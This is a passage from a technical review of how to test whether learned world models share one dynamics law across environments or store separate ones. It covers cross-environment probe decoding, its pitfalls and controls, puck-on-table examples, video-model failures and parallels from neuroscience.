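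The evidence against memorised layouts is good, though the model had some help. Its input included a full description of the starting state, so it never needed a stored map. The household's rules also stayed the same throughout. Opening a drawer has the same effect in a new kitchen as in an old one, which makes this test more like launching the puck from a new spot on table A than like moving it to a new table. Similar success rates could hide different transitions, but another check makes this less likely. When the researchers replayed in the real game the actions that agents had chosen inside one of the models, the success rate was on average 96% of what the agents achieved by playing the real game directly. (That was in the ordinary ALFWorld test, without new rooms.)

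Li and colleagues also trained one model jointly on three, four or five environments, with 1,000 recordings from each, and compared it with models trained on 1,000 recordings from a single environment. Joint training generally helped, with the largest gains in TextWorld, a collection of text adventures, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The exception was StableToolBench, a simulation of software tools, where separate training worked better. They suggest that the joint model reuses physical, procedural and narrative dynamics across tasks. This may explain part of the gain, though it is not obvious what dynamics an online shop shares with an adventure game. The joint model was also trained on three to five times as much text in total, much of it in the same turn-by-turn format, and practice with that format could explain some of the gain.

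### New combinations of familiar rules

A network can also face a new environment made entirely of familiar parts. In *Scaling to Adapt*, Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026) built two visual grid worlds with hidden rules, or mechanisms, such as rotating the direction of each command or making the agent bounce back when it hits something. In one world, the networks trained on single mechanisms and then had to predict the effect of two at once. In the other, they trained on some combinations and were tested on different ones. The researchers kept the weights fixed and supplied up to 256 transitions from the new environment as context.

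The benefit of context is the gain in accuracy over having none. Between the smallest and the largest training budget, it grew by 34.5 percentage points in the first world and 75.7 in the second. Since the combinations were absent from training, the networks could not have recognised them as stored environments. Two further experiments in the first world addressed whether the networks learned each environment afresh. Transitions from a different layout still helped when the same mechanisms applied, and the benefit depended on keeping each action paired with its outcome. A network that only looked up what had happened in a given square could not have used transitions from another layout. The networks must have extracted something about the rules that holds across layouts, which the maze results do not establish.

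The networks may still have stored the mechanisms as separate items and learned to combine them. That would still be sharing, but it might not extend to a rule with a new strength. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of charged particles, two models could predict a new mixture of familiar charges, but only the one built with charge as a separate factor could extrapolate the law. Yan and colleagues also found that, in their first world, the largest training budgets made some predictions for unseen combinations worse while training loss kept improving. Wang and colleagues' four-environment network showed the same pattern.

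### Video models and the nearest training case

The claim that video models copy the closest training case comes from Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They trained video generators from scratch on simulated balls, gave them the first three frames of a new video, and measured the balls' speed in the frames the models generated. For a ball in uniform motion, one of the larger models had an average speed error of 0.012 when the ball's size and speed were within the training range, barely above the 0.010 introduced by the measurement itself. Outside that range, the error was 0.427, and neither larger models nor a hundred times more data reliably reduced it.

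One experiment by Kang and colleagues resembles the puck's third table. They trained a model on slow balls, with speeds from 1.0 to 1.25, and fast balls, from 3.75 to 4.0, and tested it on speeds in between. The generated balls tended to drift towards the slow or fast speeds, although the opening frames showed the true speed and nothing was acting on the ball. With a narrower gap, the model interpolated correctly for most speeds. In another experiment, they trained a model on videos of fast balls moving to the right and on mirror images of the same videos. When they started a slow ball moving to the right, it sometimes reversed direction. They suggest that a mirrored video was the closest match the model had. It is hard to think of a sensible law of motion that would produce this reversal.

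Other results from the same paper fit the copying account less well. In collisions, the model did well on unseen pairs of speeds as long as the training pairs surrounded them. In busier scenes with several falling objects, the share of implausible videos for new combinations of objects fell from 67% to 10% as the number of training combinations rose from 6 to 60. Another test examined which training cases the model treats as closest. A model trained on red balls and blue squares turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls in all 1,400 trials. Kang and colleagues conclude that it matches cases by colour before shape. But a general rule such as "blue things are square" also fits that training set, so the model could have produced this result without storing cases.

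Every ball in the uniform-motion videos obeyed the same law, because speed is part of the state and not a parameter like γ. The failures therefore show that a network can behave as if it had separate rules even within a single environment. When testing several environments, poor predictions on a new table may come from unfamiliar speeds rather than the new friction.

More recent video models have not solved the problem. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Motion Without State*, tested nine models that were current in September 2026 on more than 5,000 videos of a ball rolling along tracks or bouncing off flat deflectors. They kept the physical law and the starting state fixed and changed the visible geometry. With a prompt that did not mention the outcome, the ball crossed 43 of 49 barriers that were higher than its starting point, which conservation of energy forbids. Its speed followed the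 local slope of the track, but a long descent added little speed, as if the model retained information about how far the ball had dropped only briefly.

The researchers also tested whether each model followed a consistent but wrong law. They fitted a bounciness and a friction to each model's collisions with a single deflector, then used them to predict its bounces in scenes with three deflectors. This improved the predictions for only one of the six models that produced enough usable collisions. Even a law fitted to the three-deflector scenes missed the ball's direction by 15° to 74°. The models may have copied the nearest training case, but the study did not compare the videos with training data, and other findings suggest other causes. In four models, the same scene implied gravity 5.6 to 7.3 times stronger in a three-second clip than in an eight-second one. In three models, a bump further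 along the track altered the ball's path before the ball reached it.

These models generate a whole clip at once, so they may have no rule for computing the ball's next state from its current one. In that case, neither "shared dynamics" nor "separate models" describes them well. World models that predict step by step from an agent's actions work differently, and the results apply to them only loosely.

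### When a shared law fails

A network can also fail in a new environment because its single law is accurate only over the range on which it trained. Take the family of rules that all fit tables A and B, and set c to 2.5:

v′ = [r + 2.5(r − 0.9)(r − 0.7)]v.

This single smooth formula applies to every table. At γ = 0.2 it predicts 0.775 of the speed, close to the correct 0.8. At γ = 0.5 it predicts 0.7, exactly as a network would if it had stored table B's rule and applied it to the new table. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* notes that learned simulators often apply the law from training to a new parameter value. The puck example shows that this behaviour can occur without a set of stored laws.

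*PhysiCalWorld* (2026) describes a version of a world model that received the true physical parameters, including damping, during both training and testing. Within the training range, it was more accurate than a version that inferred a dynamics code from context, but its accuracy fell sharply when the damping went above or below that range. It cannot have misidentified the environment, because it had the correct damping value as an input. It had probably learned to use that value reliably only where it had training data. The version that inferred the code did much better outside the range. The researchers suggest that it probably learned patterns in the motion instead of overfitting to particular parameter values.

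Prediction may also fail because of how the network represents the situation. *Before We Adapt* (2026) trained two kinds of world model in one room of a four-room grid world and tested them in the other rooms without further training. Their performance depended strongly on the format of the observations. When the observations gave the agent's position and direction, prediction errors rose in the unseen rooms, especially as the inputs moved further outside the training range. A rule such as "a step forward adds one to the position" holds in any room, but a network that has received coordinates from only one room may encode larger ones badly and apply a correct rule to the wrong state. Prediction error alone would not distinguish this from a failure to learn the rule.

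## Cross-environment decoding: how it is done and what it has found

Decoding a network's internal states can help distinguish a badly encoded state from a wrong transition rule, which prediction error alone cannot do. A single rule needs its inputs in one format, so if the network uses one rule for every table, a probe trained to read speed on table A should also work on table B. If the network has a separate model for each table, the probe may fail.

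Researchers usually probe a world model within one environment at a time. *LeWorldModel* fits probes in three tasks, reading an agent's position in one and a cube's position in another. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) adds a training target meant to organise latent states around physical quantities. For each environment, it fits probes to 50,000 latent states and tests them on 5,000. Probe scores obtained this way show that the latent state encodes a quantity in each environment, but not that it encodes the quantity in the same way across environments.

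### The procedure

Testing the format takes five steps:

1. Train the world model on all the environments and freeze its weights.
2. Run it on recorded episodes from each environment. Save the latent state at every step, together with the true physical values from the simulator.
3. Fit a probe to the states from every environment except one.
4. Apply the probe, unchanged, to the environment left out.
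5. Fit a matched probe in that environment and score it on separate episodes. Its score is the ceiling for the transferred probe.

The researcher then repeats steps 3 to 5, leaving out each environment in turn. The environment left out of the probe's training should normally be one that the world model trained on, because the aim is to find out how the model stores the environments it has learned. An environment that is new to both the probe and the world model also tests how the model's representation generalises.

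Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the data should be split by whole episodes. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) holds out 20% of episodes when it probes simulated pendulums, cart-poles and robot arms. For angles, it decodes the cosine and sine separately so that 359° and 0° are not treated as far apart. It also trains a control probe on shuffled target values and scores it against the true ones to estimate the error of a probe that has learned nothing.

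The episodes from different environments should cover similar states. If rough tables stop most pucks early, the speeds on those tables vary less, and R² falls even when the probe's errors are no larger. A mean squared error of 0.01 gives an R² of 0.9 if the variance of the speeds is 0.1, but only 0.5 if it is 0.02.

### Leaving out an environment or a value

Suppose there are six environments, which combine three table frictions (0.1, 0.2 and 0.3) with two puck sizes. The network represents friction only as a label, with (1, 0, 0) for 0.1, (0, 1, 0) for 0.2 and (0, 0, 1) for 0.3. If a researcher leaves out only the large puck at 0.3, the probe learns from the small puck what (0, 0, 1) stands for and reads the friction perfectly. If the researcher leaves out both environments at 0.3, the probe has not been trained on (0, 0, 1). With the usual preference for small weights, it reads 0.15, the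 average of the other two frictions.

If only one environment is left out, a network that stores a separate label for each friction value can therefore appear to represent friction as a quantity. Leaving out every environment that shares the parameter value is a much better test. Shared values are easy to miss. For example, Pinon and colleagues test LeMémoire in one condition with a damping of 0.001 and in another with the same damping plus added friction.

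In the stricter test, a probe that has learned nothing scores below 0. It returns the average of the training values, which moves away from whichever value is missing. With N equally common values,

R² = 1 − (N / (N − 1))².

If each value of a quantity is held out in turn, a probe that only predicts the mean of the remaining values has an R² of −1.25 for three values and −0.07 for thirty. Its predictions also have a correlation of −1 with the true values, so a negative correlation need not mean that the network stores the quantity backwards.

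### Decoding the state and decoding the dynamics

Position and velocity change from step to step, so a researcher can train a probe for either one in a single environment. Friction is constant within an environment, so a matched probe for friction is impossible. On table A alone, the probe would have no variation to fit, and R² would be undefined. The number of environments therefore limits the evidence about friction more than the number of frames does, since ten thousand frames from two tables contain only two values of friction.

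Decoding the state shows whether the network represents the current state in the same format across environments. Decoding the dynamics helps show whether the network encodes just a label for each environment or a measurement of its physics.

Tan and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate drag from observations, which gives another ceiling for dynamics probes. Their simulation draws a new mass, drag and contact stiffness for every episode, so each episode is in effect a new environment, and they test their probes on episodes not used for fitting. The probes recovered position and velocity much better than drag. In one image-only model that predicted 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead, they reached an R² of 0.99 for position and 0.64 for velocity. When the same model was trained only on the next step, they reached 0.85 and 0.30. Across six models, the probes scored between 0.07 and 0.14 for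 drag in stretches dominated by contact, where the separate network scored 0.41.

A probe could read contact stiffness only from models that had to predict touch, as was the case for contact force in the robot recordings. Three such models scored 0.43 to 0.50, while one that received touch signals but did not have to predict them scored about 0. A dynamics probe may therefore fail because of what the model was trained to predict, in which case the failure is little evidence of whether the model memorises environments.

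### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the latent state has two entries and pucks move left as often as right, so that velocity v averages 0. The network stores velocity as (v, 0) on table A and as (0, v) on table B. A probe trained on A with ridge regression puts all its weight on the first entry. The second entry is always 0 on A, so any weight on it would fit equally well, but ridge regression penalises large weights and sets this one to 0. On B the first entry is always 0, so the probe always predicts 0 and its R² is 0.

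A pooled probe, fitted to both tables, adds the two entries and decodes velocity with an R² of 1 on each, even if the network uses entirely separate formats for the two tables. Even a perfect score from a pooled probe therefore cannot distinguish shared dynamics from separate models.

Intermediate cases depend on the cosine c of the angle between the two storage directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Without noise, the probe from A reads cv on B, so

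R² = 1 − (1 − c)² = 2c − c².

At c = 0.67 the directions are 48° apart, yet R² is 0.89. The correlation between the readings and the true velocities is exactly 1 for any positive c. If table B also stretches the stored velocity by a factor s and shifts the reading by d standard deviations, the formula becomes

R² = 1 − (1 − sc)² − d².

The table below applies the formula to several cases. It also lists the accuracy of the same probe when the sign of its reading is used only to distinguish left from right.

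| How B stores velocity, compared with A | R² | Correlation | Left/right accuracy | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 48° apart | 0.89 | 1 | 100% | 0.67 |
| Same direction, doubled | 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Perpendicular | 0 | Undefined | 50% | 0 |
| Same direction, shifted by two standard deviations | −3 | 1 | About 50% | 1 |
| Opposite direction | −3 | −1 | 0% | −1 |

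An R² of 0 can mean that the formats are unrelated or that they differ only in scale, and an R² of −3 can mean a harmless shift or a complete reversal. Correlation distinguishes these cases but does not measure the angle. With noise, a mismatched probe also lowers the correlation. If velocity has a standard deviation of 1 and each entry carries noise of 0.1, the correlation drops from 0.995 with a matched probe to 0.71 when c is 0.1.

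A study should report the transferred probe's R² and correlation, the scale and shift that would correct its readings, and the matched probe's R². The squared correlation is the R² the transferred probe would reach with the best scale and shift. The angle between the two matched probes is also useful, but their weights can differ for reasons unrelated to how the network stores the quantity, such as correlated inputs. A probe describes how a network stores a quantity, and it can mislead about the rule that uses that quantity.

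### The method in neuroscience

Much of this method comes from neuroscience. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, recorded neurons in monkeys that had learned the correct response to each of four images. Every 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four images changed without warning. After seeing one or more images under the new rules, the monkeys did better than chance on the images they had not yet seen under those rules, so they had not relearned each image separately.

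The researchers asked whether the neurons represented the current set of rules in a form that applied across images. They trained a linear classifier to identify the rule set in some conditions, such as those that led to a reward, and tested it in others. They averaged its accuracy over the possible choices of training and test conditions to get the cross-condition generalisation performance. If every condition had its own random pattern of activity, a classifier trained on all of them could still identify the rule set, but one tested on conditions left out of its training would perform at chance. In the hippocampus and two areas of the prefrontal cortex, classifiers for several variables generalised to conditions they had not been trained on. Linear classifiers could also use the same activity to separate the conditions in many other ways, so the brain can use a shared format without discarding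 what is particular to each condition.

A companion measure, the parallelism score, compares the directions along which a variable is encoded in different conditions. *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry* (Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi, 2024) defines it for binary variables. For the puck, the score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, one for table A and one for table B. Each vector runs from the average latent state when the puck moves left to the average when it moves right. With more conditions, the score is the average cosine over all pairs of vectors. In the two-dimensional example it equals c. The score ignores shifts, which can make a transferred classifier fail, so the two measures complement each other much as correlation and R² do.

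Alleman and colleagues found that transfer can depend on a network's activation function. They trained small networks to sort four clusters of inputs into two classes. Networks built from tanh units, whose response levels off in both directions, scored high on both measures. Networks built from ReLU units, which output 0 for any negative input, kept more of the inputs' original layout and scored lower. The classes were easy to decode from both kinds of network. Two world models trained on the same environments could therefore differ in how well probes transfer because their activation functions differ.

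*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* shows why the matched ceiling is useful. As the animals learned, the accuracy of ordinary decoding of a stimulus's shape did not change, but decoders trained on one set of stimuli became more accurate on another, until they approached the ceiling. The correlation between the neurons' shape preferences in the two sets rose from 0.15 to 0.48. Shape was therefore decodable from the start, and learning made the neurons encode it more consistently across the two sets.

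Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave language models a similar rule-switching game, with nonsense words in place of images. In some sessions, a model needed only one error after a switch to respond correctly to words it had not yet met under the new rules. In these sessions, a decoder for the current rules transferred between pairs of words with an accuracy of 0.850, compared with 0.754 in the other sessions, and the parallelism score was 0.495, compared with 0.407. But ordinary decoding was also more accurate, at 0.862 compared with 0.788. Most of the gain in transfer may therefore come from clearer information about the rules, and only a little from a more consistent format. Although the decoder transfers well, a parallelism score near 0.5 is far from what a single shared direction would produce.

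Their intervention is better evidence that the geometry matters. They trained the models to make these directions more parallel, without training them to predict sequences from the game. The share of sessions in which the models inferred the switch rose from 16.2% to 43.2%, though the training may also have changed other things.

A transferred decoder can also do worse than chance. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) recorded 726 hippocampal neurons while 21 patients steered an avatar to chase moving prey. They trained a classifier to decode from this activity whether the avatar was on the left or right of the screen. The same classifier had an accuracy of 0.73 when used to decode the side of the prey that the patient went on to catch. For the prey that the patient ignored, its accuracy was 0.32,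 below the 0.5 expected by chance. A classifier trained on the caught prey had an accuracy of 0.26 on the ignored prey.

The researchers conclude that the brain uses a reversed axis for the ignored prey, as in the last row of the table. An accuracy of 0.26 is as informative as 0.74, because swapping the answers turns one into the other. The reversal could also come partly from the game. If the ignored prey was usually on the opposite side of the screen from the avatar, activity related to the avatar would produce the same pattern. Either way, a test that looks only for scores above chance would count this systematic relationship as a failure to transfer.

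### LeMémoire: reading hidden physics from a dynamics code

Researchers have swapped decoders between versions of the board game Othello. Pinon and colleagues ran one of the most detailed tests with physical dynamics. Their method, LeMémoire, adds a memory of past transitions to a world model trained with one fixed set of dynamics. Each entry holds three successive latent states with their actions, the latent state that followed, and the original model's error in predicting that state. A network called the reader takes the entries in no particular order and compresses them into 16 numbers, from which it computes the dynamics code. As the agent acts, the memory grows and the code changes, while all the weights stay fixed. The memory carries over from one attempt to the next as long as the dynamics stay the same.

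In PushT, an agent pushes a block into a target position. They trained the version for this task on 5,200 environments that differed in friction, damping, the response to commands and other properties. In 80% of training samples, the memory came from the same environment as the sequence the model had to predict, but from other moments.

LeMémoire plans by searching for actions whose predicted outcome comes closest to a goal image. When the dynamics of PushT were outside the training range, it succeeded in 72.3% of attempts, compared with 50.3% for the same model trained on the same environments without a memory. With a different underlying world model, the memory raised success on Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm, from 23.1% to 62.3%. In a task with a robot arm and a cube, however, one version did slightly worse within the training range than its counterpart without a memory. The memory's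 contents also mattered. In PushT environments that combined two changes, success was 53.2% with the right memory, 40.0% with an empty one and 19.8% with a memory from another environment.

To find out what the code contains, they fitted a linear probe to the codes of all environments but one and used it to predict the parameters of the one left out. R² was 0.84 for damping, 0.62 for pusher gain (how strongly the pusher responds to commands), 0.57 for command lag and −0.43 for friction. They then repeated the test, fitting the probe without any environment that shared the left-out value. R² fell only slightly, to 0.80 for damping and 0.51 for pusher gain, so the code seems to represent these two parameters more as continuous quantities than as a separate label for each value. They report no figure for command lag in this stricter test.

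The friction result is puzzling, because the code does respond to friction. Among environments chosen to vary in friction, the codes fall in order of friction along one direction, even beyond the training range. Several explanations could fit both findings: other parameters may move the code in the same direction, the codes may follow friction along a curve that a linear probe cannot match, or the probe's readings may be shifted. A correlation for the friction probe would help narrow these down.

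The training method also makes the successful probes harder to interpret. Three of the six LeMémoire models learned partly from a teacher, a small network that received the true parameters of each training environment and produced a target for the dynamics code. The probes were almost certainly run on one of these three, because pusher gain varies only in PushT and the paper's plots of the codes come from a PushT model that had a teacher, the one built on LeWorldModel. Its code was therefore trained partly to match a function of the same parameters that the probe reads. Such training can make a parameter readable from the code without making the model use it correctly. The model from Tan and colleagues that predicted the effect of drag in the wrong direction had also been trained on targets derived from the true parameters.

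There is better evidence that LeMémoire's predictor uses its code correctly. Pinon and colleagues kept the scene and commands fixed and moved the code in a straight line from the original environment's code to a changed environment's code. The changed environments had rotated commands, amplified commands or a doubled pusher gain. In all three cases, the new code more than halved the typical distance between the predicted and actual end of a push, and random changes to the code of the same size did worse. These findings do not replace the missing probe results without a teacher.

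They also trained the PushT model without a teacher, and it kept 70% to 88% of the improvement in planning that memory provides. For the Reacher model, which also had no teacher, they tilted the table by eight different amounts, a change that never occurred in training. The distance between the model's code for each tilted environment and its code for the original ranked all eight tilts correctly. This is encouraging, but a code that reflected only how unusual the motion was would give the same ranking.

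All these results concern the dynamics code, not the latent state. LeMémoire's image encoder stays frozen, so a given image produces the same latent state whatever the friction. Its environments also share a state format by design, so a position probe that transferred between them would not be evidence of what the model had learned from training on many environments.

### Friction across different backgrounds

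A dynamics code could also pick up features unrelated to dynamics, such as the look of a room. *T2-z* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in a robotic world model with a 32-number code for each environment. Training alternates between adjusting the network's weights to reduce prediction error, with the codes fixed, and adjusting the codes, with the weights fixed. The model never receives the physical parameters. In a new environment, the researchers freeze the network and adjust a fresh code until the predictions fit one or two recorded interactions.

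In the test, a simulated robot pushed a block across tables with different friction in 30 visually different scenes. When the researchers plotted the codes along their two directions of greatest variation, codes from different scenes formed one pattern that followed friction and did not separate by background. The average error in the block's predicted position was 3.71 pixels, compared with 8.03 for a model without a code. When the researchers used the predictions to choose a push, the block reached its target region in 66.7% of trials, up from 45.8%.

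The common pattern is more persuasive than it would be with a teacher, because the model never received the friction values during training. But the plot shows only two directions of a 32-number code, and the background could still affect the others. The lower prediction error does not rule this out, since a code that mixed friction with appearance could also improve predictions. A direct test would fit a friction probe to codes from some backgrounds and friction values, then apply it to codes from backgrounds and friction values left out of the fit.

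## What success or failure of a transferred decoder shows

Suppose a probe fitted to a puck's speed on table A reads the speed on table B as accurately as B's own matched probe does. This could mean that the network uses one law of motion on both tables, but a successful transfer has several other possible explanations, and so does a failed one. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) fit probes on simulations from a network's training range, test them on simulations with physical parameters outside it, and take success as confirmation of "a robust physical invariant, not a memorized correlation".

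### Two lookup tables behind one speed axis

In a hypothetical network, the latent state for the puck has two entries. The first is the speed, in the same units on both tables, and the second is 1 on table A and 0 on table B. To predict the next speed, the network looks up the current speed in one of two stored lists, which it selects using the second entry.

| Current speed | Next speed in A's list | Next speed in B's list |
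|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

A speed probe fitted on A puts all its weight on the first entry. On B it has an R² of 1 and a correlation of 1, with no shift, and the cosine between the two storage directions is also 1. Yet the network plainly holds two separate models. Changing the 0.56 in B's list to 5 would ruin the forecasts on B and leave those on A untouched, and the probe would still read every current speed correctly. (In a cart-pole test, *Understanding the limits of latent world models* likewise found perfect decoding alongside corrupted transitions.)

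Probing for friction has the same problem. Suppose the second entry holds γ itself, and the network stores a separate list for each training friction and uses the list for the nearest friction. A friction probe fitted at 0.1 and 0.3 would still read 0.2 correctly. This would show that the network represents friction as a quantity, but not that it applies a single rule across frictions.

Some real systems combine a shared state with separate dynamics by design. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents ConfigWM, a world model for scenes full of moving distractors. Its encoder receives an image and a short text query, such as "red ball", and mainly represents the object the query names. For a version called Unified ConfigWM, the researchers trained one encoder on pooled data from three environments: a ball moving between two rooms, the block-pushing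 task PushT, and a robot arm moving a cube. They then froze the encoder and trained a separate dynamics model for each environment.

Sharing the encoder made little difference to success rates in two of the three environments. Averaged over all levels of distraction, Unified ConfigWM succeeded in 96.7% of attempts in the two rooms, compared with 96.8% when each environment had its own encoder, and in 43.4% in PushT, compared with 40.4%. With the cube, sharing the encoder lowered the success rate from 69.3% to 59.5%, and random actions succeed there 53.3% of the time.

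A position probe might well transfer from the ball in the two rooms to the block in PushT, even though the two dynamics models share no weights. Shen and colleagues did not test this. They fitted each probe on 1,000 frames from one environment at one level of distraction and tested it on 400 other frames from the same setting. A cross-environment test would have to use the encoder's output directly, because each environment also has its own trained projector. The projector compresses that output into the 192 numbers that the dynamics model receives, and different projectors could arrange those numbers differently.

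Successful transfer still makes shared dynamics somewhat more likely, because a single rule usually needs its inputs in one format. How much more likely depends on how often networks with separate rules would pass the same test. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of networks with a shared rule pass, and that 80% of those with separate rules also pass because the environments look alike. Someone who began with a 50% belief in shared dynamics should raise it only to 54%. If the environments look less alike and only 30% of the networks with separate rules pass, the belief should rise to 76%. Good controls also make a pass stronger evidence, because they make the test harder to pass for reasons other than shared dynamics.

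### Transfer that comes from the input

If the same camera films two tables of the same colour, images with the puck in the same spot are identical. Any fixed function of the image, trained or untrained, then gives the same output for both tables. A position probe trained on one table therefore has to transfer to the other, and so does a speed probe if the network receives several frames at once.

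*CALIPER* (Mehta and Baviskar, 2026) shows how misleading results from a simple scene can be. In its simulation, a puck strikes a box of unknown mass and friction twice at known speeds, and the videos show both slides in full. A third video stops at the moment of contact. A linear readout takes a frozen network's features of the videos and the speed of the third strike, and predicts how far the box will slide. The researchers compared eight representations, including raw pixels and a vision transformer with random weights. They fitted and tested each readout within one type of scene, so this is not cross-environment decoding, but the same difficulty applies. The table gives R² for three of the eight representations and for the strike speed alone.

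| Input to the readout | Fixed camera, empty table | Camera, lighting and clutter varied |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, a trained video model | 0.995 | 0.974 |
| Raw pixels | 0.996 | 0.861 |
| Untrained vision transformer | 0.977 | 0.476 |
| Strike speed alone | 0.524 | 0.514 |

With a fixed camera, each slide distance corresponds to a fixed pattern of pixels, which even an untrained network with random weights preserves. When the camera moved between videos, the untrained network predicted slide distance no better than strike speed alone did.

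In both scenes, Mehta and Baviskar also replaced the first two videos with videos of a different box. This removed the whole benefit of the videos, even for the untrained network in the simple scene. So the untrained network's score came from evidence about the right box, but extracting that evidence required no training. Varying the appearance does not fully solve this problem, because raw pixels still scored 0.861. A study of transfer needs its own untrained baseline, in the same environments and with the same probe.

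An untrained network has also passed a transfer test. Tan and colleagues' best trained network reached an R² of 0.88 for contact force on new robot tasks, but the same network scored 0.91 before training. Force was one of its inputs, and the random weights passed it on in a form the decoder could read. The model that predicted only visual features scored −0.16, which shows that training can also destroy a format that transfers.

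Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, turn this concern into a criterion. They count a world model as learned only if no decoder of the same simple type can read it from the raw input. (Their definition covers the representation of the current state and leaves the effects of actions aside.)

One of Internò and colleagues' tests shows why the decoders applied to the network and to the raw input should be of the same type. A network predicted the motion of a turbulent gas, and a probe read the gas's total internal energy in simulations outside the training range. The probe's readings had a correlation of 0.83 with the true energy, compared with 0.32 for a linear regression on the raw input. But the probe applied the same weights at every location and added up the results, whereas the regression had to learn separate weights for every location.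 Pressure is one of the network's inputs, and the total energy is 1.5 times the pressure, added up over the gas, so the first kind of probe could read the current energy exactly from the raw input. The actual target was the energy one step later, which is probably not much harder to read. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched the probe's readings, they found 1.48 times the pressure. By Li and colleagues' criterion, this transfer is weak evidence that the network learned anything about energy.

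Similar input is a less likely explanation for a decoder's success when the same event looks different in each environment. *Olaf-World* (2026) trains a probe to identify eight basic actions from codes that a model infers from first-person video, then applies it unchanged to third-person video. The probe transfers better than one fitted to codes from an earlier system, and the same is true when transferring from third-person to first-person video. A step forward changes the two views in different ways, so similar pixels are unlikely to explain the result. However, the model's training included an objective that aligned the codes with the effects of actions, so their common format is partly a result of that objective.

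### Correlated labels and similar trajectories

A probe can also transfer because it reads a different quantity that happens to correlate with the intended one. Suppose every recorded puck starts at position 0 with speed 1. Its speed is then always 1 − γx, where x is the distance it has covered. On table A, a speed probe would succeed even if the network stored only position, because speed there is always 1 − 0.1x.

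On a table with friction 0.11, the same probe has an R² of 0.97 over the launch and the first five steps. On table B its R² is −0.85, but its correlation with the true speed is still exactly 1. A study that reported only correlations would find perfect transfer of a quantity the network does not represent.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns of a considerable risk of spurious correlations because internal states have so many dimensions, and recommends testing probes on data that vary in ways relevant to the task. For the puck, that means launching it from many positions at many speeds, so that position no longer predicts speed, and using the same launches on both tables. Tan and colleagues built matched episodes of this kind, which begin in the same state, receive the same actions and differ in only one physical parameter. A friction probe should also be tested at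 moments when position and speed are the same, because pucks on rough tables stop sooner and the probe could otherwise infer friction from position.

A powerful probe may also learn the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a way to measure this risk. They trained probes to read parts of speech from a language model, then gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising words. On the real task, a linear probe had an accuracy of 97.2% and a small neural network 97.3%. On the control task, they scored 71.2% and 92.8%. The difference between a probe's two scores, called selectivity, was therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the neural network. Barez and colleagues note that low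 selectivity leaves it unclear whether the probe relied on the structure of interest.

For the puck, a researcher could run a control that divides the table into 20 strips and gives each a random "speed", the same on both tables. A powerful probe could memorise the strips' values on A and use them on B. However, this control would not detect a network that stores only position. A linear probe cannot map position along one axis to 20 arbitrary values, so it would fail the control and appear highly selective even though it was reading position instead of speed. The researcher would have to vary the launches to discover the mistake.

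Shuffled labels can also help detect leaks between the training and test data. If each episode receives the friction of a randomly chosen other episode, a probe should score no better than 0 on new episodes. A clearly higher score suggests a leak, such as frames from one episode appearing in both sets. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026), a study of language models, guards against such a leak by keeping each chain of reasoning within one set.

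Their results also show that a probe can beat chance on a new task and still perform much worse than on its original one. The probes predicted whether a model would answer correctly when an internal state from a run with a chain of reasoning was inserted into a run without one. For both language models in the study, they beat chance in 587 of the 600 transfers between tasks. For one of the models, the average score was 0.84 within a task, 0.71 between tasks of the same type and 0.65 between tasks of different types, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the advantage over chance was therefore lost between tasks of different types.

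### When a shared rule defeats the probe

A transferred decoder can fail even when the network uses one rule in every environment. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the network stores velocity as (v, 0) on table A and as (0, v) on table B, and a probe trained on A has an R² of 0 on B. Suppose the network estimates friction from the context and multiplies both entries by 1 − γ̂. This single rule, with friction as a parameter, works on both tables because it treats the two entries alike. The probe's failure correctly shows that the formats differ, but the network does not have separate dynamics for each table.

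A shift or a change of scale is easy to detect, because adding one constant and multiplying by one factor corrects the decoder's readings. If the whole representation is rotated, as can happen in transformers trained on several versions of Othello, the researcher has to fit an alignment, a map that turns B's latent states into A's. When speed is the only quantity tested, this adds almost nothing to a matched probe, because if any linear probe can read the speed on B, some linear map can place that speed on A's axis. Allowing only rotations, one overall scale and a shift makes the test stricter, because the angle between the position and speed axes then has to be the same in both environments.

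An alignment can also fit noise. For latent states of 192 numbers, an unrestricted linear map with a shift has 37,056 parameters, enough to match 193 pairs of states perfectly even if the pairs are random. The researcher should therefore fit the alignment on some episodes and test it on others.

Even that may not be enough. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, studied model stitching, in which a small trained layer feeds one network's internal states into the later layers of another. They could stitch image classifiers to networks trained on different tasks and kinds of data, and even to clustered random noise. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) takes the standard precaution: it fits the connecting layer on training data and measures similarity on test data. But this would probably not expose the noise if the test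 samples came from the same clusters, because the layer only has to map each cluster to a region that the second network assigns to one class. A better test for the puck would fit the alignment at some speeds and apply it at others.

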